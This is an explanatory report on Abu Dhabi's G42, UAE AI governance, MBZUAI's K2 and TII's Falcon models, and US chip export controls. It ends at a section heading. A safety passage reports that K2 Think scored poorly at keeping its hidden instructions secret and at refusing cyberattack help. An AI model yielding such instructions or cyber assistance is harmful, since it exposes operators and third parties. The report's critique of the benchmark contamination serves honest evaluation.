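# G42 and the UAE's national AI strategy and technology alliances

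## Who directs AI policy in the UAE, and where does G42 fit?

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Peng Xiao, its chief executive, founded it in 2018. It runs data centres, sells AI software to governments and companies, and works with OpenAI and Microsoft in the UAE. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 is nominally a private company, but in practice it is much closer to the state than that status suggests.

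The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family and government. Abu Dhabi has most of the oil and so most of the money. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president of the federation. The ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is vice president and prime minister. AI policy comes from both men. The federal cabinet, which the prime minister leads, has an AI minister and a national AI strategy. Abu Dhabi has its own AI council, investment companies, and G42.

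Both governments want AI to replace part of the income from oil. In the UAE Embassy's *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), a brochure for American readers, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba described an economy moving "from commodities to 'compute'". Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the idea seems to be that a country with spare energy and capital can sell it much as it sells oil. Builders measure a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). Abu Dhabi institutions also publish AI models, notably the Falcon and K2 families. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a fully open one also comes with its training data, code and method.

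### The national strategy and its minister

Sheikh Mohammed launched the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017 and that year appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama minister of state for AI, the first such post in the world. The launch provided little detail. *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) listed sectors from transport and healthcare to space and agriculture. It also cited potential savings of 50% from less paperwork and simpler transactions, but gave no baseline or date.

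A longer document followed, apparently in late 2018: the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Its aim is to make the country one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, through eight objectives:

- build a reputation as a destination for AI business
- use AI to make priority sectors more competitive
- develop a local ecosystem of AI firms
- put AI into government services
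- attract and train talent
- bring world-class research to local industries
- provide data and the infrastructure to share it
- ensure good governance and regulation

The priority sectors are energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity.

The strategy's headline figure, AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) of extra output, is an estimate of what the UAE would gain if every industry automated as much as existing technology allowed, a rise of 26%. It is an upper limit with no year attached, though Al Olama's foreword presented it as growth that the strategy could bring. The consultancy PwC, using a different method, had forecast a gain of AED 353 billion by 2030, or 13.6% of the much larger economy it expected by then. The strategy's drafters called the similarity of the two figures almost a coincidence. Rasheed, in *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy*, reported a more recent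 and higher target, that AI should contribute 20% of GDP by 2031, which is not in the strategy document.

The strategy gave the minister many tasks but little power to compel anyone. His AI Office was to broker partnerships, help other ministries use AI and train people, including every senior government official and about 2,000 science and engineering graduates a year. It funded research on an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays and planned a seal of approval for trustworthy AI companies. A separate UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, with members from all seven emirates, oversaw the strategy. The strategy includes no budget for the AI Office. It includes AED 2 billion of support for innovators, but that money is in the Mohammed bin Rashid Innovation Fund. Its seventh objective covers data infrastructure, but the strategy has no targets for chips or data-centre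 power, which have since become the core of the UAE's AI effort.

Al Olama's brief has grown since, expanding in 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work. In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed created a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority with Al Olama as chairman, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026). The authority absorbs the UAE Data Office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm and Al Olama's old office. It reports directly to the cabinet, and its mandate includes the national AI strategy, as Middle East AI News reported in *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. The change gives Al Olama significantly more authority, especially over government data.

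Yet other people are in charge of the federal government's most ambitious AI target. In April 2026 the government set out to use agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, in 50% of its sectors and operations within two years. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, chairs the taskforce for this, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers, oversees it.

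Al Olama exerts much of his influence by speaking for the country abroad. At the United Nations in July 2026, he argued that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority, as Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*. He told CNBC that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop, according to *عمر العلماء* (2026), published on 8 October in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. He described the country's stance as "cautious optimism" and thought that the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic. Asked about recent leaks and security breaches involving AI laboratories, he answered that people greatly overestimate what the systems can do. He also objected to the word "laboratories", saying that it makes profit-seeking companies sound like public-interest bodies with no liabilities, when the real issue is how to hold them to account.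 He described the UAE's own rules as proactive but not restrictive.

A week later he said that AI must earn trust, through risk-based oversight and accountability, before it gets wider decision-making powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). The two statements are broadly compatible, since the first is about developing AI and the second is about handing decisions to it. But they are in some tension with a two-year deadline for putting agents into half of the federal government.

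### Abu Dhabi's own chain of command

In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). The council therefore belongs to the emirate, not the federation. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, it develops and carries out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment in Abu Dhabi. This includes the expensive work that the federal strategy left out.

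Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council. He has been national security adviser since 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023, and he also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund of about $790 billion. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince, is vice-chairman. The other four original members were Peng Xiao of G42; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state investment company Mubadala; Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs the emirate's finance department; and Faisal Al Bannai of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent of the institute that makes the Falcon models.

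The president enlarged the council on 12 February 2025 (Akin, *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC*, 2025). Sultan Al Jaber, federal minister of industry and head of the state oil company ADNOC, was one of the three new members. Al Olama is on neither the first list of members nor the second, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office published in *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*.

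The first large act of AIATC, a public council, was to set up MGX, a technology investment company with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. The council announced MGX on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after its own founding, according to the dates in the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs AIATC, MGX and G42, called MGX a "national champion". MGX has since invested abroad, including in France.

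### G42's owners, directors and companies

Sheikh Tahnoon is G42's chairman and controlling shareholder. Mubadala took a minority stake in 2020, when it handed over two technology companies, Khazna and Injazat. The American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021 and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, each for a minority stake.

The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven board members of G42, the emirate's largest AI company, for the board's year-end meeting in 2025: Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Silver Lake's co-chief executive Egon Durban, and Martin Edelman. The first four also sit on AIATC, the council Abu Dhabi set up to govern AI in the emirate, and were four of its six members when it was formed.

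These are the group's main companies:

| Company | What it does |
|---|---|
| Core42 | Cloud computing and AI infrastructure for governments and businesses |
| Khazna | Builds and runs data centres |
| Inception | Makes AI products and language models, including the Arabic-English model Jais |
| Presight | Analyses large data sets, mostly for public bodies; has traded on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange since 2023 |
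| AIQ | Makes AI for the oil and gas industry; Presight owns 51% and ADNOC 49% |
| M42 | Runs hospitals, clinics and diagnostic laboratories |
| Space42 | Operates communications satellites and sells mapping and satellite data |
| CPX | Provides cybersecurity |

G42 is less of a pure AI business than its reputation suggests. It had about 25,000 employees in 2024, and M42, its healthcare company, which grew out of a merger with Mubadala's healthcare arm, reports more than 20,000. If both counts are right, most G42 employees work in healthcare. The growth of Khazna, its data centre company, is a better guide to the AI side. Khazna had three data centres totalling 40 megawatts when G42 acquired it in 2020. Two years later it merged with the data centre business of the telecoms group e&, which gave it twelve sites and a projected 300 megawatts. The UAE-US AI Campus now planned for Abu Dhabi would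 have five gigawatts.

### Does G42 carry out the ministry's strategy?

There is little documentary evidence that the ministry writes the strategy and G42 executes it. The 2031 strategy does not mention G42, though the company already existed when the strategy was being completed. Al Olama is not among G42's named directors. The strategy, the two AIATC resolutions, the statement on G42's board and the announcements of its recent government contracts mention no contract, shared board seat or joint programme between the AI Office and G42. A smaller agreement could exist outside those documents, but a formal chain of command would probably appear in at least one of them.

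The 2031 strategy does resemble G42's current work. It made energy a priority and proposed a pilot project to help the country understand world oil supply and demand. It also called for AI in government transactions and for secure data infrastructure. G42 now does versions of all three, mostly for Abu Dhabi's government and its state companies. The strategy seems to be an early statement of aims that Abu Dhabi's leaders shared and then pursued with their own money and through their own company, rather than a set of instructions for G42.

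Three contracts from 2026 show how this works.

On 10 February Inception signed a partnership with the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026), which is modernising the emirate's administration and wants it to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Inception's software will go into the back office, starting with procurement and personnel. In procurement it will automate supplier registration, place routine orders through virtual purchasing assistants, and help officials negotiate and draft requests for proposals. In personnel it will match Emirati jobseekers with posts on the government's talent platform, and adjust the matching as data comes in on who gets hired and who stays. The department expects about 25 uses of AI in procurement and at least 10 in personnel. It has identified more than 200 across the government, over 100 of them already running, so G42's part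 in the programme is substantial but far from all of it. The department gave no price. Inception sells to the government and will also supply the software the government uses to register suppliers and write tenders, which deserves more notice than it got.

In the same month, the Central Bank of the UAE announced a partnership with Core42 to develop a "sovereign" cloud for the financial sector, meaning a shared and regulated computing environment under national control. The central bank is a federal institution, so G42 can evidently work for the federation without going through the AI minister.

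The third agreement is the most ambitious. On 2 November, ADNOC signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*. OpenAI supplies the models and Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents. ADNOC supplies industrial data, and G42 supplies computing infrastructure inside the UAE. The first application will plan the development of oil and gas fields. ADNOC says the system could cut the time needed to produce a plan from months to hours, with human experts still overseeing the major decisions. Later, the partners want agents to weigh supply, demand, prices and margins before any crude is extracted. The system is not yet in operation, and the partners have disclosed neither the value of the deal nor a rollout date.

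G42's role in that deal is to host another company's AI, but ADNOC already buys AI from within the G42 group. In 2025 AIQ announced a three-year contract to put its ENERGYai platform into ADNOC's exploration and production business. Unusually, the price was disclosed, at $340 million, but ADNOC owns 49% of AIQ.

### Speed against accountability

Three men involved in these deals sit on AIATC, which makes the emirate's AI policy. Al Jaber heads the customer, ADNOC; Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the supplier, G42; and Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled witnessed the November signing.

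Defenders of the UAE's way of governing point to its speed. Al Olama has called the government "very agile" and able to "move very quickly", in a remark about policymaking in general that the UAE Embassy reprinted for American readers. Peng Xiao more specifically credits Sheikh Tahnoon's leadership for G42's progress, but he is praising his own chairman. Still, the argument does not depend on who makes it. A large data centre needs a policy decision, a security judgement, capital and a builder, and in most countries those come from separate institutions that can each cause delay. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon has a leading part in all four. MGX launched seven weeks after AIATC was founded, which is decent evidence that this arrangement saves time.

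*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) makes the opposing case. It compares the national AI strategies of six Gulf countries, including the UAE, and finds a common preference for "soft regulation", which relies on strategies and ethical principles instead of binding rules. The paper argues that this helps innovation move fast, but leaves doubt about whether anyone can enforce the principles and invites "ethicswashing", the display of high standards that nobody applies. It also argues that, under strong central leadership, the state may dominate any consultation. The paper discusses Gulf governments in general, but Sheikh Tahnoon's position strengthens the concern about enforcement, because soft rules depend on officials who are willing to press a company, and in the UAE the official and the company's owner can be the same person.

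G42 gets some outside scrutiny, since Smith and Durban represent investors with large sums at stake and Microsoft has a reputation to protect. But they answer to shareholders in the United States and have no duty to check whether Abu Dhabi's government is paying a fair price for Inception's software. On present evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about domestic contracts. Speed is a good reason to let one person decide where a data centre goes, but a much weaker reason to keep the price of a procurement system secret, because publishing it would delay the programme very little.

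## How do G42, MBZUAI and TII divide the work of building AI models?

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute outside the G42 group, makes Falcon, the best-known family of AI models from the UAE, though people often credit it to G42. G42 has done most of its own model work with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The university's current model family is K2, which is unrelated to Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

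### Who answers to whom

G42 and MBZUAI share some of their leaders. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, is on the university's board, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a G42 director, chairs its trustees, according to a joint announcement by MBZUAI and G42 (2025). In May 2025, the university's president, the machine-learning researcher Eric Xing, founded its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which builds the K2 models and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The university is also training 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, according to MBZUAI (2026).

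TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Faisal Al Bannai is ATRC's secretary-general and an adviser to the president, and Najwa Aaraj is TII's chief executive. Neither is a named director of G42. TII's and G42's lines of command meet in AIATC, the council that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

### What G42 contributed to Jais and K2

G42 and MBZUAI first worked together on Jais, an Arabic-English model released in August 2023 with 13 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. G42's company Inception led the project, MBZUAI supplied researchers, and the American chip maker Cerebras supplied hardware and engineers. They trained Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in California that Cerebras had built with G42. G42 accounted for 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. Because Arabic text is scarce, more than half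 of the training material was English. The group's later models include Nanda for Hindi, Sherkala for Kazakh and, in December 2025, a 70-billion-parameter Jais 2.

G42's part in K2 Think is harder to identify. MBZUAI and G42 launched this 32-billion-parameter reasoning system together in September 2025, but everyone who wrote the technical paper worked at IFM. The system was built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on public data collections, and run on Cerebras hardware. G42's Peng Xiao credited MBZUAI, "supported by the UAE ecosystem". G42's most likely contributions were money and access to Cerebras machines, though the partners did not say so explicitly.

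Building K2 Think on Qwen, a Chinese model, was awkward for a national project. It also undercut the launch claim that K2 Think was "fully open source", since Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data. IFM responded by training its own base model. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team designed the model's vocabulary to handle both English and Arabic efficiently.

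In January 2026 G42, Cerebras and IFM released K2 Think V2, which is built on that base. MBZUAI (2026) called it the first version to be open "from end-to-end", which implies that the original was not. The European Open Source AI Index's *K2* entry lists public data, weights and training code for V2, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026. It is a set of six models with 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion parameters, meant for devices from watches to company servers. The two largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The flagship uses 23 billion of its 375 billion. A routing system sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it. IFM also trained the models to generate blocks of tokens in parallel, which it says makes them about three times faster.

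G42 seems to have had no part in building K2 Horizon. IFM launched it alone, a clear change from the two K2 Think launches, and MBZUAI's announcement does not mention G42. The announcement lists Compass among the services hosting the models, alongside Cerebras, Amazon's AWS and Nebius. Core42, G42's cloud company, sells access to AI models under the Compass name, so G42 probably distributes K2 Horizon. The announcement does not identify whose chips trained the models, and G42 could have supplied some of the computing capacity without publicity.

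The flagship model was also not fully open when IFM published its model card. MBZUAI had announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and method. According to the card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the final weights are available, but the data, training code and intermediate versions "will be released".

### How K2 Think reasons with 32 billion parameters

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines six techniques, most of them already known. Two change the model, two help it while it answers, and two make it faster.

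The team began with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had not tuned for reasoning, to imitate long worked solutions in maths, code and science from an existing public dataset. Maths scores rose sharply in the first third of this training and then levelled off.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempted about 92,000 problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforced the responses that led to correct answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 questions, this improved the fine-tuned model by only 5%. The same training improved the original Qwen model, which had not been fine-tuned, by nearly 40%, although it still scored much lower. The researchers suspect that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning. They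 also tried to save computation by limiting answers to 16,000 tokens before allowing 32,000, but the result was worse than with no reinforcement learning.

Before K2 Think answers a question, a separate language model picks out the key concepts and writes a short plan, without solving anything. K2 Think receives the plan with the question and writes three full answers. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs and discards the worse one each time.

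This help raised the score on AIME 2024 from 86.3% to 90.8%, and on a harder contest, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, from 66.5% to 73.8%. Choosing among three answers accounted for most of the overall gain. Planning alone slightly lowered the AIME 2024 score. With both techniques, the final answers were up to 12% shorter, but this figure overstates the saving because Cheng and colleagues counted only the tokens in the final answer, and the system writes three answers.

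The extra work is tolerable because the system is fast. It produces about 2,000 tokens a second, against roughly 200 on an ordinary cloud service, so a 32,000-token answer takes 16 seconds. Cerebras's chip is a whole silicon wafer that holds the entire model in its memory, which avoids the delay of fetching parameters from elsewhere. The team also used speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together.

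K2 Think therefore gets much of its strength from other models' worked solutions and from extra computation when it answers. This is a legitimate way to build a good small system, but it makes comparisons with other models easy to get wrong.

### The dispute over its scores

Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which helps run the MathArena benchmark, published a critique within days of the launch. They found that 87 of the 173 problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest of the four maths tests, were also in K2 Think's training data. They objected that K2 Think had three tries and outside help while its rivals had one try and no help, and that the K2 Think team had run some rivals at weaker settings than their makers recommend.

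The paper's own numbers support much of this. K2 Think scored 68.0 overall in maths, ahead of OpenAI's much larger open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B (67.2) and DeepSeek V3.1 (64.4). But the overall score weights each test by its number of questions, so Omni-MATH-HARD, the test with the contamination, makes up 66% of it. On the other three tests, K2 Think averages 81.9, behind both GPT-OSS 120B (85.4) and DeepSeek V3.1 (86.0). Without the planner and the judge, K2 Think's overall score falls to about 63.6, below the 65.8 scored by an Nvidia model of the same size, also built from Qwen2.5.

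The coding results also contain an error. Cheng and colleagues wrote that K2 Think easily beat the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, by 64 to 42, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. But their results table gives GPT-OSS 20B a score of 73, and the 42 belongs to a different model.

The closest thing to a reply was MBZUAI's paper on the next version, *K2 Think V2* (2026). *K2 Think V2* describes the new training data as "fully decontaminated from downstream evaluations" and cites tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. It does not mention ETH Zurich or withdraw the earlier scores, but decontaminating the data and citing independent tests were the right fixes. Artificial Analysis found that the extra reasoning training raised K2-V2's long-context score from 33% to 53% and cut its hallucination rate from 89% to 52%, which is still high for a system that the developers recommended for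 investment decisions.

### Falcon's turn to small and Arabic models

TII first focused on building large models. It released Falcon 40B in the spring of 2023 under a licence that required royalties from large commercial users, but soon moved it to Apache 2.0. Falcon 180B followed in September 2023 and was then one of the largest open-weight models. Its stricter licence required companies to get TII's permission before selling access to the model as a hosted service.

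TII then turned to smaller models. Falcon 2 in 2024 had 11 billion parameters, and the largest model in the Falcon 3 series, that December, had 10 billion. Falcon-H1 (2025) went up to 34 billion, with a design that needs less memory for long texts, and an Arabic version followed in January 2026. TII probably made the change because of cost. Developers elsewhere soon matched Falcon 180B with much smaller models, and keeping up at the largest sizes would have required ever more computing power.

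The newest model, Falcon-Emirati, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in the Emirati dialect. TII built it from the Arabic version of Falcon-H1, using Emirati texts, standard Arabic material on local heritage, and synthetic data. It came out in October 2026 with two other models, Al Bayan reported. Falcon-ASR transcribes speech in six language varieties, including Emirati Arabic. It has 1.6 billion parameters and outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model on Emirati speech. Falcon OCR Arabic reads text, tables and formulas from images. Hakim Hacid, a senior TII researcher, said the team chose areas where Arabic AI still has much room to improve.

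### How the current models compare

In the table, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. Terminal-Bench tests practical tasks on a computer's command line, and Alyah tests knowledge of Emirati dialect, idiom, heritage and poetry. The developers reported the scores themselves, except where the table credits Artificial Analysis.

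| Model | Parameters | Openness | Languages | Scores | Independent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon flagship (September 2026) | 375 billion | Weights released, data and code promised | Not specified at launch | GPQA Diamond 87.3%, Humanity's Last Exam 32.0%, Terminal-Bench 70.2% | None in IFM's launch material |
| K2 Think V2 (January 2026) | 70 billion | Weights, data and code released | Mainly English, some Arabic | Long-context reasoning 53% (Artificial Analysis) | Joint first for openness at release (Artificial Analysis) |
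| Falcon-Emirati (October 2026) | 7 billion | Offered through TII's Falcon Chat | Arabic, especially Emirati dialect | Alyah 84.83% | None in TII's announcement |

K2 Horizon and Falcon-Emirati have not been scored on the same test, and comparing them would mean little. Falcon-Emirati beat every open model that TII tested on Alyah, but few other developers have tried to serve the dialect that Alyah covers.

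K2 Horizon's flagship is a strong open-weight model, though not the best. In IFM's own comparison, it equals or beats Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test with scores for both. It mostly trails GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with twice as many parameters, which scores 77.9% on Terminal-Bench and 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. The flagship leads GLM 5.2 by 65.3% to 59.9% on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools, but scores only 8.6% on research-level physics, compared with GLM's 20.9%. These are good results for a model that uses 23 billion parameters at a time, compared with GLM's 40 billion.

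The 32-billion-parameter version is much less impressive, although MBZUAI promoted it as among the most capable models of its type for running locally. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* reproduces results in which it scores 36.6% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 79.8% for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The label "Stage1" suggests that IFM plans to train it further, but the gap is very large.

### Rivals or partners?

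By late 2026, MBZUAI was building general-purpose models and publishing most of what went into them. TII was making small models for Arabic text, speech and documents. G42 was increasingly hosting and selling AI, including OpenAI's, while still doing some model-building through Jais.

A September 2026 agreement between TII and Core42, a G42 company, fits that pattern. It covers work on "digital sovereignty", meaning that sensitive data and the systems that protect it stay under UAE control. According to Technical Review Middle East's *Core42 and TII partner to boost UAE digital sovereignty*, Core42 provides its cloud and TII contributes its research in cryptography and cybersecurity. They signed the deal at GISEC Global, a cybersecurity trade fair. It shows that the two can cooperate when each has something the other lacks, but it does not cover building models together.

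There is still plenty of duplication in models. Jais 2 and Falcon-H1 Arabic appeared within two months of each other, and both serve Arabic speakers. K2 Horizon's three smallest models are in the size range where TII has concentrated since 2024. An AIATC plan that assigned each body its own territory would probably have prevented at least the overlap in Arabic. The split looks more like the result of separate choices by TII, which left the most expensive contest, and G42, which found a larger business in infrastructure. Some duplication may be useful, because two teams working on Arabic can check each other's results, and it costs little compared with a data centre.

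### What they have published on safety

G42 and TII, but not MBZUAI, were among the 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the risks they would regard as intolerable. G42 published its framework on time, but TII does not appear to have published one.

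G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework concentrates on the risk that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse and tighter security against theft, both graded on four-level scales. If G42 cannot provide the safeguards, it must restrict the model's release, and if it cannot provide the security, it must pause further development. A board that includes the chief responsible AI officer and the general counsel oversees the process. G42 may presume that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have already found to be below it. This shortcut is sensible for a company behind the frontier, but it means that G42 may seldom have to run the full tests. It is unclear whether the framework covers the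 K2 models, which belong to MBZUAI.

MBZUAI tested K2 Think's safety before the dispute over its scores began. Cheng and colleagues ran 100 cases from each of 23 public safety tests and reported an overall score of 0.75 out of 1. The system was good at refusing openly harmful requests and at continuing to refuse over long conversations, but it scored only 0.47 on refusing to assist cyberattacks and 0.35 on keeping its hidden instructions secret. The researchers published these weak results in full and still released the model.

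K2 Think V2 did better. MBZUAI reported that it refused 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits security flaws. It was weakest in the area covering privacy and physical safety, where its safety rate was 83% and its developers labelled the risk "critical".

These tests mostly measure refusals, which offer limited protection in an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to comply. What the retrained model could help them do matters more. G42's framework addresses that question, but the published summaries for K2 Think and V2 do not. For K2 Horizon, neither the launch announcement nor the flagship's model card includes any safety results. TII's announcement of Falcon-Emirati has none either, but this matters less because a 7-billion-parameter dialect model is unlikely to help an attacker much. K2 Horizon's flagship is far more capable than either version of K2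 Think, and IFM built it for agentic work, so publishing a safety evaluation was more important for K2 Horizon than for K2 Think.

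## What does the alliance with the United States give the UAE, and at what price?

G42 cannot run data centres for advanced AI without American approval. Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that design most of the processors for training large models, need their government's permission to ship them to many countries, including, since 2023, the UAE. Through the alliance, the UAE gets these chips and partners such as OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

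### How G42 left China

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. Its data centres had Huawei equipment, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2023 American intelligence agencies warned that these links could give China a route to American technology. That October the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to dozens more countries, including the UAE. Peng Xiao announced in December that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

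Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment followed in April 2024. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drew up in consultation with both governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including the $1.5 billion invested in G42.

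### Chips in instalments

President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, along with a framework for cooperation between their governments. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the framework allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% of them for G42. Emirati companies and funds were to invest more in American digital infrastructure, including Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. MGX had already become one of Stargate's first investors that January. The UAE's best-known promise, $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, covers far more than AI, so it is a poor measure of what the UAE gave in return for the chips.

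American chips reached the UAE slowly. In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported G42's response that it had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the chips as well as house them. A month later the department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. By May 2026 the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE, according to Ambassador Al Otaiba.

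The largest change came on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE to group A:5 under American export rules, which includes NATO members and other close allies. Until then, the UAE was in two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. It is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate their export controls. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

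The licence exceptions depend on American approval of each recipient by name, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, which corrected some news reports that presented the change as licence-free trade for the whole country. The rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets an exporter send advanced AI chips without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Approval can also allow exports under a second exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, satellites and equipment for oil, gas and nuclear power.

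| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None given |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None given |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but the department intends to favour its applications | No | Not applicable |
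| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless the department approves them | No, unless the department approves them | Not applicable |

Approval does not override American bans on particular uses and users. G42 also has less favorable terms than its American partners. To stay on the list after 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again. The rule does not define what counts as becoming an American company.

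G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, TNW wrote in September 2026, citing Bloomberg. Another option was a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment. A sale would be remarkable because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, but TNW argued that American ownership is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. However, G42 can reapply for approval, and the rule gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide. A second temporary approval seems more likely than a sale, although G42 would then be planning a multi-year project around a permission that Washington can let lapse.

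### How G42 says it guards the chips

G42 keeps the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls. The company says it developed the system under Commerce Department guidelines, in a release published by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. In a spring 2026 statement, the State Department described the system as "already operational" and tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

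The more unusual safeguard is the "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials see how G42 uses the chips. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every workload and token cryptographically and checks in real time that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised it before Congress as a voluntary step.

The common operating picture is less finished than these descriptions suggest. G42 said in a November 2025 release that the chip licence built on one the two countries had developed. The following spring, the State Department still described G42 and its partners as "exploring" one, and the embassy now calls it a pilot. Even a complete record of workloads would not reveal who owns a customer. A Chinese company could rent computing time through a subsidiary or a front, so the checks on customers matter at least as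 much as the cryptography.

### The campus and its first 200 megawatts

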